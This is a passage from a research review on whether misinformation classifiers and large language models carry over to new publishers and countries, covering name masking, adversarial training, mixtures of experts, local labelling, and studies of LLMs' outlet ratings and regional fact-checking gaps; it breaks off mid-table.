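The existing data seem to allow a limited version of the missing test. Researchers could train a classifier on American publishers only, then compare its performance on foreign publishers with its performance on held-out American publishers of similar size, leaning and reliability. The labels would still reflect American judgements, but that helps when testing whether patterns learned from the text transfer, because the same rating rules would apply to both groups.

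Without such a test, the losses in the table can't be added up to predict the loss in a new country. The political splits already include new publishers, which may also cause some of the topic loss. And several changes together could cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. For example, a classifier faced with an unfamiliar topic might still rely on a familiar publisher's style, but in a new country both may be unfamiliar.

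### What publisher labels say about an article

Even a classifier that predicted every publisher's rating perfectly would misjudge many articles. In a hypothetical example, 30% of articles from unreliable publishers and 2% of those from reliable publishers contain a serious falsehood. Given 1,000 articles from each group, the classifier would flag all 1,000 from unreliable publishers, although 700 of them contain no serious falsehood, and would pass 20 articles from reliable publishers that do. Its MCC would be 1 for predicting publisher ratings but only 0.38 for identifying articles that contain a serious falsehood.

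A loss of 0.10 on new publishers therefore means the classifier became worse at recognising what kind of publisher wrote an article. Its ability to detect falsehoods may have fallen by more or less than that, or it may never have detected them. Comparing the splits is still useful because the labels mean the same thing in every row.

Verhoeven and colleagues checked 157 articles by hand. Reading articles is the right way to find out how well publishers' ratings describe them, but this sample has less than one article for every three publishers, so it can't show which publishers' labels are misleading. Even if the articles were a random sample, an overall percentage based on them would have a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points. A small error rate could also be concentrated in one group, such as the foreign publishers, without the sample revealing it.

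For some purposes a publisher's rating is the best label available. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) studied how X's algorithm recommends posts, and labelled posts according to the websites they linked to. The paper explains that these labels measure the credibility of the source rather than the truth of the claim, because nobody has yet checked a post's claim when X first recommends it. Even this method labelled only about 2.2% of the records in the dataset.

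People can label some properties of individual articles fairly consistently. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports correlations between three annotators of 0.90 to 0.92 for whether headlines were deceptive and 0.66 to 0.82 for bias in the article. Researchers could use labels like these to test whether a classifier that transfers to new publishers has learned to detect deceptive headlines or only the kind of outlet that tends to print them. The labels would not measure whether an article's claims are true, and annotators from one country might miss deception or bias that readers in another would notice.

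## Methods for making a classifier carry over

Researchers have tried many ways to make classifiers depend less on the publishers, names and topics in their training data. Of the 30 studies that Braz and Digiampietri reviewed, 22 aimed for a classifier that would work in any domain, and eight adapted one to a particular domain. The experiments below measure gains on new publishers or data sets. None changes only the country, so they give indirect evidence of how well a method would work abroad.

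### Masking names

The simplest remedy is to remove the cues before training. Verhoeven and colleagues masked publishers' references to themselves but left in bylines, attribution messages and requests for donations, partly to keep the benchmark realistic. Their classifier still lost 0.10 in MCC on new publishers. Bozarth and Budak had earlier deleted publishers' names and still saw a large drop.

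The names of people in the news are a separate cue. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, found that 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" in a set of fact-checked headlines from 2007 to 2015 were in false ones. In a set of posts about COVID-19, the figure for "donald trump" was 98%. They trained BERT on each of four data sets and tested it on the other three, treating names in several ways. One was to replace each person's name with the office or occupation listed in the database Wikidata, so that Obama and Trump both became "President of the United States". These are average accuracies, calculated from their results:

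| Treatment of names | Same data set | Other data sets | Other data sets, without the COVID-19 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 78.7% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| All names deleted | 76.8% | 60.6% | 58.8% |
| All names replaced by type (person, place and so on) | 77.4% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| People replaced by office or occupation | 77.4% | 60.2% | 59.1% |

Deleting every name raised accuracy on other data sets by about four points, slightly more than the Wikidata method did. But nearly all the gain came from the COVID-19 posts, where average accuracy rose from 53% to 66%. On the other test sets it rose by about a point, and on celebrity news it fell. Judging by the scores, one test set held just 51 articles, so a single article could move its result by two points.

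The Wikidata method was meant to carry over between years and may work less well between countries. A classifier trained on American news would learn a weight for "President of the United States" but learn little about "Prime Minister of the United Kingdom". A broader label such as "head of government" might solve that, though the topic words would remain in the text.

### Rewriting articles

Wan and colleagues proposed having a language model rewrite every text, before both training and classification, to remove the shortcut cues their earlier rewriting had added. The model can paraphrase the text, summarise only what matters for authenticity, or neutralise a particular property, such as sentiment. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy on 16 data sets when the cue pointed to the opposite label in the test. Without any added cue, DeBERTa scored 80.2%.

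| Added cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Author's age | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| Author's gender | 74.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% | 72.8% |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but that figure is for another classifier, whose score rose from 6.8% to 63.9%. In the first four rows, nine of the twelve scores with a remedy are still below 50%, so DeBERTa followed the cue more often than not. In the last two rows, where the cue was barely present, rewriting lowered scores by one to five points, which is roughly the loss from using the method on articles that don't need it.

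These tests used artificial cues and didn't include new publishers or regions. A summary would remove photo credits, requests for donations and much of a newspaper's house style, so it might well help a classifier with new publishers. But it would keep the names and the topic, and it could leave out the one false detail in a long article.

The rewriting could also introduce a new shortcut. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama 3 to imitate writers of a particular age or gender, it often refused to rewrite misinformation, citing the misinformation as the reason. If such refusals replace the articles in the training data, a classifier can learn that a refusal means "unreliable".

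Another approach is to train on altered articles without rewriting the ones to be classified. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector trained on articles with altered sentiment also performed well on articles rewritten in a news publisher's style. This is encouraging, but the rewritten articles tell the same stories, whereas a foreign publisher also covers different events.

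### Adversarial training against publisher recognition

Masking requires someone to decide which words identify a publisher, while adversarial training leaves that to a second classifier. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) used adversarial training to predict whether articles leaned left, centre or right. This task differs from predicting reliability, but in both a classifier can learn to recognise the publisher instead.

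Their network has three parts. An encoder turns an article into a representation, a label predictor uses the representation to predict political leaning, and a publisher classifier uses it to predict who published the article. The encoder and the label predictor are trained to minimise

label loss − α × publisher loss

where each loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and α sets how much weight the publisher loss gets. The publisher classifier is trained to make its own loss as small as possible. The encoder therefore tries to help the label predictor and hinder the publisher classifier.

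A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the publisher classifier makes this possible in ordinary training. It passes the representation forward unchanged. When the training algorithm sends corrections back through the network, the layer multiplies those from the publisher classifier by −α. A correction that would have made the publisher easier to recognise now makes it harder. With a learning rate η (the size of each step), the encoder's update is

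new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of label loss − α × gradient of publisher loss)

Suppose α is 0.7 and a small increase in the encoder's response to the word "Reuters" would lower the label loss by 0.2 and the publisher loss by 0.5. The objective would rise by 0.15 (−0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5), so training would reduce that response. If a small increase in the encoder's response to exaggerated language lowered the label loss by the same 0.2 but the publisher loss by only 0.1, the objective would fall by 0.13, so training would increase that response.

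Baly and colleagues used 34,737 articles from 73 publishers, with labels for individual articles from the website AllSides. They tested on 1,200 articles from 12 publishers:

| Training | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test publishers also in training | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Test publishers new, no remedy | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Test publishers new, adversarial training | 40.6% | 46.2% |
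| Test publishers new, triplet training | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy on new publishers by 9.5 points, to less than five points above a baseline that gave every article the same label. The LSTM still scored below that baseline. BERT's lead was larger on macro F1, which weights the three classes equally. Its score rose from 0.36 to 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the baseline. Each result comes from a single training run.

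Triplet training worked better. It uses sets of three articles, in which the first two share a leaning but come from different publishers, and the third comes from the first one's publisher but has a different leaning. The encoder learns to place the first two closer together than the first and third. This trains it to ignore the publisher, but it requires publishers whose articles have different labels. Only 1,080 articles in the collection had a different label from their publisher's, and each of the 35,017 triplets must contain at least one of them, so the method reused each one at least 32 times on average. Such triplets don't exist in a collection that labels every article with its publisher's reliability rating.

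### The limit on removing publisher information

Copied labels also limit adversarial training. Let S be an article's publisher, Y its label and Z its representation. The mutual information I(Z;S) is the number of bits that the representation reveals about the publisher, and it is zero if the two are independent. When each publisher has only one label, S determines Y, and

I(Z;S) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y)

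The first term on the right is the information the representation has about the label. The second is the information it has about the publisher once the label is known. Neither can be negative, so a representation with no information about the publisher (I(Z;S) = 0) also has none about the label (I(Z;Y) = 0), and a classifier that uses it can do no better than guessing.

Removing only part of the publisher information can still be useful. In a collection with eight reliable and eight unreliable publishers of equal size, identifying the publisher takes 4 bits, of which 1 is the label and 3 distinguish publishers with the same label. The ideal representation keeps the label bit and discards the other 3, so the best possible publisher classifier would be right one time in eight. Reducing its accuracy to one in sixteen, which is chance, would destroy the label as well. Researchers can avoid this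 by not setting α too high, or by training a separate publisher classifier within each class, which penalises only the 3 bits.

Even the ideal representation doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work on a seventeenth publisher. The encoder could memorise all sixteen publishers and their labels, then put only the labels into the representation. The penalty wouldn't prevent this because it restricts what the representation contains, not how the encoder computes it. In practice, the penalty can favour features shared by several publishers with the same label over features specific to one publisher, which probably explains gains like Baly and colleagues'.

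The same equation holds with the country in place of the publisher. If all the reliable training articles are British and all the unreliable ones American, removing every sign of the country also removes every sign of the label. Horne and colleagues' UK-trained classifiers came close to this. Researchers who want a representation that ignores the country therefore need both reliable and unreliable articles from each country. If the share of reliable articles differs between countries, removing signs of the country still removes some information about the label, though less.

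The results for reliability labels are not encouraging. In *Breaking domain barriers*, Liguori, Pisani and colleagues (2025) tested EANN, an adversarial method that removes features tied to particular events, on five data sets, leaving each out of training in turn. Its macro F1 was between 0.35 and 0.51. This is only weak evidence against the approach, because EANN was designed for posts with images and does not target publishers.

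### Mixtures of experts

Liguori and colleagues' own method, MERMAID, keeps the differences between domains and is meant to use them. It first trains a small classifier for each data set on top of a frozen DeBERTa. It then fine-tunes copies of each classifier on 300 articles from each of the other data sets, and merges the copies adapted to the same data set into one "expert". For a new article, a network called the gate assigns each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the final score is the weighted average of the experts' scores. If three experts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 that an article is fake, and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the final score is 0.73.

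MERMAID beat four earlier methods on all five data sets, but its macro F1 was still low, between 0.52 and 0.65, and the comparison did not include an ordinary fine-tuned transformer. Dell'Oglio and colleagues made that comparison on ten data sets. The first two columns of F1 scores are for classifiers trained on the nine data sets not used for testing. The last two are for classifiers trained on 200 items from each of the ten, including the one used for testing.

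| Test data set | DeBERTa, nine others | MERMAID, nine others | DeBERTa, 200 from each | MERMAID, 200 from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Cidii | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| FakeVsSatire | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Fakes | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Horne | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Infodemic | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ISOT | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
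| LIAR-PLUS | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| NDF | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Politifact | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

MERMAID was the best of the trained models in six of ten tests on data sets left out of training, counting one tie. Some of the other models' rows in the results table look like copying errors, so the comparison with DeBERTa is more reliable. MERMAID beat DeBERTa on eight data sets, but its average lead was only about four points because it did much worse on Infodemic and ISOT. Its score of 0.81 on Politifact is impressive, although the training data still included LIAR-PLUS, whose labels come from the same fact-checking site.

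With only 200 items from each data set, MERMAID fell well behind. Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute this to routing collapse, in which the gate gives almost all the weight to one expert regardless of the article. They measured how unevenly the gate spread the weight, on a scale from 0 (ten experts share equally) to 3 (one expert gets everything), and found values between 1.6 and 3.0 on every data set.

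The gate is supposed to send articles from a single data set to the matching expert, so a high value there isn't a fault in itself. The value of 2.42 on a test set drawn equally from all ten data sets is stronger evidence of a fault. If the researchers calculated it on batches that mixed the data sets, one expert was getting about 80% of the weight. The F1 of 0.25 on Cidii also suggests that the gate was relying on the wrong expert.

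More data helped on some test sets but not others. In a separate test on six data sets, doubling the sample from each raised MERMAID's F1 from 0.52 to 0.82 on Cidii but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.54 on the combined test set. Liguori and colleagues saw a similar problem on CoAID, a collection about COVID-19, where the gate always chose the same expert.

A version for regions would have one expert per country and might rely mostly on the British expert to classify an Irish article. It would need plenty of labelled news from several countries, which most regions lack.

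### A small labelled sample from the new region

The best argument for labelling some local articles comes from the same table. When Dell’Oglio and colleagues trained DeBERTa on nine data sets and tested it on the tenth, it had between about 27,000 and 71,000 training items and an average F1 of 0.60. When they trained it on only 2,000 items, including 200 from the test data set, the average was 0.81. On Cidii, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.94. The only data set without a gain was Fakes, where DeBERTa did no better than guessing either way.

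Some of this gain must come from shortcuts. The 200 items were a random sample of the data set, so they probably shared publishers with the test items, and on ISOT a classifier can learn Reuters' style from a few articles. Someone who labels 200 Kenyan articles from four publishers might see a similar gain on those four and little improvement on a fifth. Labeling a few articles from each of many publishers, and testing on publishers outside the sample, would be better.

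Liguori and colleagues added even fewer labelled articles from the new data set. MERMAID's scores mostly rose as the sample grew, but were unstable on CoAID. They give the largest sample as 0.02% of the new data set, which would be a tenth of an article for a collection the size of Politifact, so they probably mean 2%, or about ten articles.

Local labels are the only method in this section that can correct for concept shift. For example, if raters in the new country count satire as reliable, a classifier can learn this from a few dozen labelled satirical articles, but not from the text alone through masking or adversarial training.

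Finding enough unreliable articles is difficult. If 5% of a country's news is unreliable, a random sample of 200 articles will contain about ten. Researchers will usually have to search for more, for example on websites that local fact-checkers have criticised, and then account for their sample having a much higher share of unreliable news than the country does. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of performance. If a classifier wrongly flags 20 of 100 reliable local articles, the true error rate on such articles could easily be from about 12% to 28%.

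### Large collections with publisher labels or no labels

When nobody can label local articles, researchers may still have a large collection from elsewhere whose only labels are publisher ratings. Kishi and colleagues compared two ways of using such a collection. They trained BERT on a small data set with article-level labels and added about 408,000 articles from the 2019 NELA collection, either with their publishers' labels or unlabeled.

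The unlabelled articles were used in virtual adversarial training, a form of semi-supervised learning. For each article, the algorithm finds the small change to the article's numerical representation that would alter the prediction most, then penalises the classifier according to how much the prediction changes. This makes predictions more stable under small changes to the representation. It needs no labels because it compares the classifier's predictions before and after the change. Despite its name, the method does not involve a publisher classifier.

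The table shows macro F1 on data sets left out of training. The last column is for BERT trained on NELA's publisher labels alone.

| Trained on → tested on | Small data set only | With NELA, publisher labels | With NELA, unlabelled | NELA alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle → FakeNewsNet | 0.437 | 0.572 | 0.443 | 0.600 |
| FakeNewsNet → Kaggle | 0.462 | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.671 |
| Kaggle → ISOT | 0.816 | 0.927 | 0.616 | 0.961 |
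| FakeNewsNet → ISOT | 0.482 | 0.940 | 0.461 | 0.961 |
| ISOT → Kaggle | 0.354 | 0.704 | 0.401 | 0.671 |
| ISOT → FakeNewsNet | 0.224 | 0.589 | 0.232 | 0.600 |

Adding articles with publisher labels raised F1 by an average of 27 points. In the two rows without ISOT, the average gain was about 17 points. Those rows are the better guide because Kishi and colleagues themselves call ISOT unsuitable for testing generalisation, and NELA probably includes Reuters articles, which would make the ISOT test easy.

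In five of the six rows, NELA alone did better than NELA combined with the small data set. The article-level labels therefore added almost nothing, and the improvement seems to come from the size and variety of the NELA collection. This fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that performance drops less on new publishers when classifiers are trained on more publishers.

Virtual adversarial training raised F1 by 0.7 points when the training and test articles came from the same data set, but lowered it by an average of 1.4 points on other data sets. Kishi and colleagues suggest that the method spreads the biases of the labelled data to the unlabelled articles. If BERT has learned from ISOT that anything unlike Reuters is fake, more stable predictions will only make it apply that rule more consistently. The unlabelled articles came from NELA rather than the test data sets, so the experiment doesn't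 show whether unlabelled articles from the new region would help.

### Information from outside the article

A classifier can also use information about the publisher that does not depend on how its articles are written. Baly and colleagues tried two sources, the publisher's Wikipedia page and the short biographies of up to 1,000 of its Twitter followers. On new publishers, the Wikipedia page alone gave 41.9% accuracy, no better than always choosing the most common label. The biographies alone gave 62.7%, compared with 51.4% for the best classifier that used only the article. Combining the biographies with that classifier gave 72.0%.

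The biographies of a publisher's followers can predict an article's political leaning without the article itself, because nearly all of a publisher's articles lean the same way. But all of a publisher's articles share the same biographies, and the test had only 12 publishers with 100 articles each. A score of 62.7% amounts to getting seven or eight publishers right, and one more would have added about eight points. Followers' biographies are also a more obvious clue to political leaning than to reliability.

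Neither source is sure to work in another country. Supporters of an Indian party describe themselves in different words from American Republicans, so a classifier would have to learn the new vocabulary from labelled Indian publishers. Baly and colleagues note that the division into left, centre and right also differs between countries. New websites may have few followers and no Wikipedia page. Similarly, Liguori and colleagues point out that methods relying on readers' comments perform worse where few people comment.

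Gruppi and colleagues' network of publishers that copy from one another is more promising in principle, because copying can be measured in any country or language. It did better than article text on new publishers, but its errors on *The Guardian* showed that using it in a new country would mean rating at least some publishers there first. If most other publishers there copy from the rated ones, it could still need far fewer ratings than a text classifier.

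## Large language models as news classifiers

A large language model may contain information about publishers in a country where nobody has labelled any articles. It wasn't trained for this task on one region's labelled articles, so it can't have learned from them that one website's donation request predicts the label "unreliable". But its general training text probably covers some countries' news and publishers far better than others'. Any regional weakness then comes from that text, which users usually can't inspect.

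Prompting can also help with concept shift, because a user can write the local labelling rule into the instruction, for example that satire counts as reliable. Some indirect evidence suggests this helps. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 questions about news outlets and trained ordinary classifiers on its answers. When they based the questions on Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left and right in 16 policy areas, all four classifiers predicted the outlets' political leaning better, by about 1 to 5 points. These questions also covered different subjects from the earlier ones, so the definitions may not explain all of the improvement.

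### Prompted and fine-tuned models on the same articles

Verhoeven and colleagues compared prompted models with their fine-tuned DeBERTa classifiers, giving each model only the first 512 tokens of an article. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored worse than the fine-tuned classifiers. Its MCC was 0.25, while theirs was 0.46 on articles from the year they were trained on and 0.33 on articles from other years. Llama-3-8B took about 70 hours to label the whole collection on one graphics processor, while each fine-tuned classifier took about 12.5 hours to train and test.

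They then tried two reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. To limit the cost, they used about 28,000 articles, two for each combination of publisher and topic:

| Classifier | F1, unreliable | F1, reliable | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

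The reasoning models' whole advantage is in the unreliable class. In terms of accuracy it is modest, since the F1 scores imply that the three classifiers were right about 71%, 73% and 77% of the time. The sample also gives small publishers more weight than the full collection does, and the fine-tuned classifiers were weakest on those. (The three rows don't quite fit a single test set with one mix of labels. The fine-tuned scores may be averages over classifiers trained on different years.)

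Dell’Oglio and colleagues included prompted models in their test on data sets left out of training. The largest contrasts go in opposite directions. The table gives F1, and the last column shows what DeBERTa achieved when its training data included 200 items from each data set:

| Test data set | DeBERTa, trained on the nine others | Qwen3-32B, prompted | DeBERTa, 200 from each |
|---|---|---|---|
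| Cidii | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISOT | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

On Cidii, which covers Islamic issues, prompting helped almost as much as 200 local labels. The other nine data sets probably contain little about Islam, so DeBERTa had few relevant examples, while Qwen's training text must have included a great deal. ISOT, by contrast, is mostly American political news, which several of the other data sets also cover. Its labels are also based on the publisher, so a model that judged articles by their content would be marked wrong for classifying a fake-news website's accurate report as true.

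The Cidii result is the most encouraging in this comparison for someone with no local labels. But these are two of ten data sets, and neither represents a country.

### What the models may have seen before

Both benchmarks consist of old, public material. The articles in Verhoeven and colleagues' collection date from 2017 to 2022, and anyone can look up the publishers' ratings. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's pretraining data may have included similar content, and that they can't control for this.

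A large language model may classify an article more accurately if the article, its label, or a fact-check of its main claim was in the model's training text. Training text that includes none of these can still help if it describes what happened afterwards. For example, a model trained in 2025 has information about how a disputed 2020 election ended, which a classifier would not have had on the night of the count.

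Suppose a model has effectively memorised the answers to 40% of the test items and classifies 70% of the others correctly. It will score 82% on the benchmark but only 70% on new articles. A fine-tuned classifier that scores 75% on both would rank below it on the benchmark but be more accurate on new articles.

The fine-tuned models aren't completely free of this problem. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, DeBERTa's pretraining data included news from September 2016 to February 2019, which overlaps with their collection. But DeBERTa is much smaller, and that text came without ratings. They conclude that the reasoning models' scores probably overestimate generalisation and that the comparison is not like for like. The same caution applies to Qwen's score of 0.92 on Cidii. The ISOT result, where Qwen was outperformed, is harder to dismiss, because that collection has circulated so widely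 that exposure should have helped Qwen there too.

A language model's training data probably contains more American fact-checks than Kenyan ones, because more copies of the American ones are online. A test on old American claims may therefore overstate the model's performance on new claims by more than a test on old Kenyan claims would. A fairer comparison would use articles published after the model's training data ends, ideally from websites that did not exist before then.

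### When a publisher's reputation counts as evidence

Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reasoning models' intermediate text often refers to publishers and people quoted in an article and to their known reliability. This looks like the source-name shortcut from the ISOT collection, but it isn't always a mistake, since readers also trust some newspapers more than others, usually for good reasons.

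The earlier hypothetical figures help to separate the two cases. Suppose that 30% of articles from unreliable publishers and 2% of those from reliable ones contain a serious falsehood. An article contains wording that is ten times as common in articles with a serious falsehood as in others. Multiplying the odds gives

unreliable publisher: (30 ÷ 70) × 10 = 4.3, or a probability of 81%

reliable publisher: (2 ÷ 98) × 10 = 0.20, or a probability of 17%

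A classifier that ignored the publisher would give identical articles from different publishers the same score and do worse on average. A publisher's reputation is legitimate evidence here because it sets the starting odds and the text can still change them, but it becomes a shortcut when the publisher's name determines the verdict regardless of the text.

The model also takes a shortcut when it relies on the name of an outlet other than the article's publisher. Verhoeven and colleagues had masked publishers' references to themselves, so the outlets named in the model's reasoning text are often ones the article quotes. Those names can mislead the model, because a conspiracy website can quote Reuters and a good newspaper has to name Infowars to debunk it.

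Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, a language model can have information about a publisher's reputation without any labelled articles from it. This could help in another region if enough people have written about its publishers. But when a benchmark's labels are publisher ratings, a model can score perfectly by recalling them, and the score is then weak evidence of how the model would perform on unrated websites.

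### Hiding and swapping the publisher's name

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested how much a publisher's name affects which news article a language model chooses. They used twelve models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 3,855 events from the website AllSides, the models chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher. Without changing the articles, the researchers hid the publishers' names, showed them, or swapped them.

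Showing the models the outlets' names substantially changed which articles they chose, and so did swapping the names. The models were more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smallest models had weak preferences, while the larger ones mostly had similar preferences. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

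This is strong evidence that the names themselves affect what models select. It is weaker evidence about misinformation, because choosing one of three professional articles is a different task from deciding whether an article is reliable. When three articles are about equally good, even a slight preference for a name can determine which one the model picks.

A model's preference for a source can also depend on how the source's name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such gaps. A foreign newspaper whose name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet might be affected similarly, although they did not test that.

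Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested models that read images. They put the names of eight outlets on screenshots of six neutral articles about subjects such as public transport. Six of the outlets are British or based in London, and the other two, *The New York Times* and the *National Enquirer*, are American. They asked the models whether each screenshot showed a credible, trustworthy news source and measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

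On the same six articles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score ranged from +6.32 (a probability of 99.8%) for *The New York Times* to −4.59 (1%) for the *National Enquirer*. The order of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, but the confidence interval is wide (0.26 to 1.00) because there were only eight outlets. The *Daily Mail* has a low Media Bias/Fact Check rating but scored +1.48 (about 81%), higher than the better-rated *Daily Mirror*.

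The question was about the source, so a model that answered it correctly would change its answer with the outlet's name, which makes the wide range of scores less alarming. Layout may also have widened the gap, because the outlets with high ratings appeared in a broadsheet layout and those with low ratings in a tabloid one. Within the tabloid layout alone, scores still ranged from +1.48 to −4.59.

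Liao and Cao also compared well-sourced and dubious versions of the same story, and found that the outlet's identity had about 1.8 times as much effect as the content. The comparison is worth repeating with a question about the article, such as whether its claims are likely to be true. A large effect of the outlet's name would then be much better evidence of a shortcut.

They found that an instruction to disregard the brand did reduce its influence, which seems to contradict Khan and colleagues. The two groups used different models, instructions and tasks, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a news classifier.

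### Ratings of publishers outside the United States

A model can use a publisher's reputation only if it has reasonably accurate information about the publisher. In the revised version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news websites from the domain name alone. The models could decline if they had no knowledge of a site. They declined more often for less popular sites, and within each company's range the larger models declined more often than the smaller ones. Only 3,077 sites, or 41%, received a rating from all nine.

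On those sites, the models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average but with experts' ratings at only 0.50. The models therefore share many errors, which a vote among several of them will not remove. Some errors were simple confusions, as when five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 eighteen questions about each news outlet and trained a classifier on the answers to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check rated the outlet's factual reporting as low, mixed or high. The classifier was right 80.6% of the time overall, but it was more accurate on American outlets than on foreign ones, and on popular outlets than on obscure ones. They did not compare American and foreign outlets of similar popularity, so the gap between the two groups may partly reflect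 differences in popularity.

Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how accurately the models rated it, which may be because the models could decline to rate a site. If a model doesn't rate the sites it has the least information about, the remaining ratings can look equally accurate at every level of popularity.

When Mujahid and colleagues gave five models only an outlet's name and asked for its rating, none did better than labelling every outlet "high", which would have been right 57.1% of the time. The best, LLaMA3-70B, scored 56.5%. Its average recall across the three classes was 61%, compared with 33% for guessing, so it did have some useful information. When it was also given five recent articles, its accuracy was 68%. Judging by the published scores, this second test seems to have used about 100 outlets divided almost evenly among the classes, so it is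 fairer to compare the 68% with the 61% average recall than with the 56.5% accuracy. That makes the gain about seven points rather than twelve.

Language models may lack information about even a country's most popular news outlets. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam tested nine models on the country's 20 most popular outlets. The larger models often declined to rate them for lack of information, and the smaller ones were more prone to making things up. If models know this little about the best-known newspapers in a country of well over 100 million people, they are unlikely to know much about a hoax website there. When a model declines to give a rating, the user at least knows that someone local needs to check.

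### The words on a publisher's homepage

A model can also judge an unfamiliar publisher by its text, but then it may use the same topical cues as a trained classifier. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B on the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets from several countries. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 33% of those. In a country where 5% of outlets are unreliable, only about 13% of the outlets it flagged would be unreliable, even if it caught 97% of the unreliable ones.

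Loru and colleagues also asked the models which words on each homepage were critical to the verdict. For unreliable outlets, the most common included "trump", "biden", "deep state" and "natural cures". For reliable ones, two of the models often gave "local news". All three models flagged reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Similarly, the fine-tuned classifiers in Verhoeven and colleagues' benchmark had trouble with right-leaning publishers.

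Some of these words are sensible warning signs in any country, such as those suggesting that a website sells natural cures for cancer. "Trump" is more like the candidate's name in the earlier naive Bayes example, which became misleading abroad. But the words a model lists to explain its verdict may not have caused it. Deleting "trump" from the homepages and rerunning the test would show whether the word had any effect.

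### Claims from six world regions

Evidence about events is more direct than evidence about publishers. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier test, *Global-Liar* (2024), which had found that GPT models did better on statements from the Global North. The new version has 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true. The false ones come from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, and the true ones from leading news outlets in each region. Models could answer "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong. The table shows accuracy when they received only the statement:

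| Region | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43% | 66% | 67% |
| Latin America | 60% | 82% | 83% |
| Middle East | 63% | 85% | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 73% | 87% | 84% |
| Europe | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| North America | 75% | 97% | 96% |

All three models did worst on Africa, scoring 29 to 32 points lower than on North America. With 100 statements per region, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and would probably score higher overall, but that doesn't mean the gap has narrowed.

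GPT-4o scored low mostly because it answered "unclear". It gave only 26 wrong verdicts across all six regions, so at least 31 of its 57 failures on African statements were "unclear". Llama 3.3 gave that answer only seven times in total, so at least 26 of its 33 African failures were wrong verdicts, compared with at most four in North America. Llama's results are therefore better evidence that a model can give wrong verdicts, rather than "unclear", more often for one region than another. It usually erred by calling false statements true, as it did for 89 of the 300.

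Coelho and colleagues also let the models look things up in Wikipedia. Accuracy fell to 32.8% for GPT-4o and 48.5% for Claude, which they describe as worse than random guessing. Separating the definite verdicts from the "unclear" ones gives a different picture:

| Model | Definite verdicts, statement only | Correct | Definite verdicts, with Wikipedia | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 416 | 94% | 204 | 97% |
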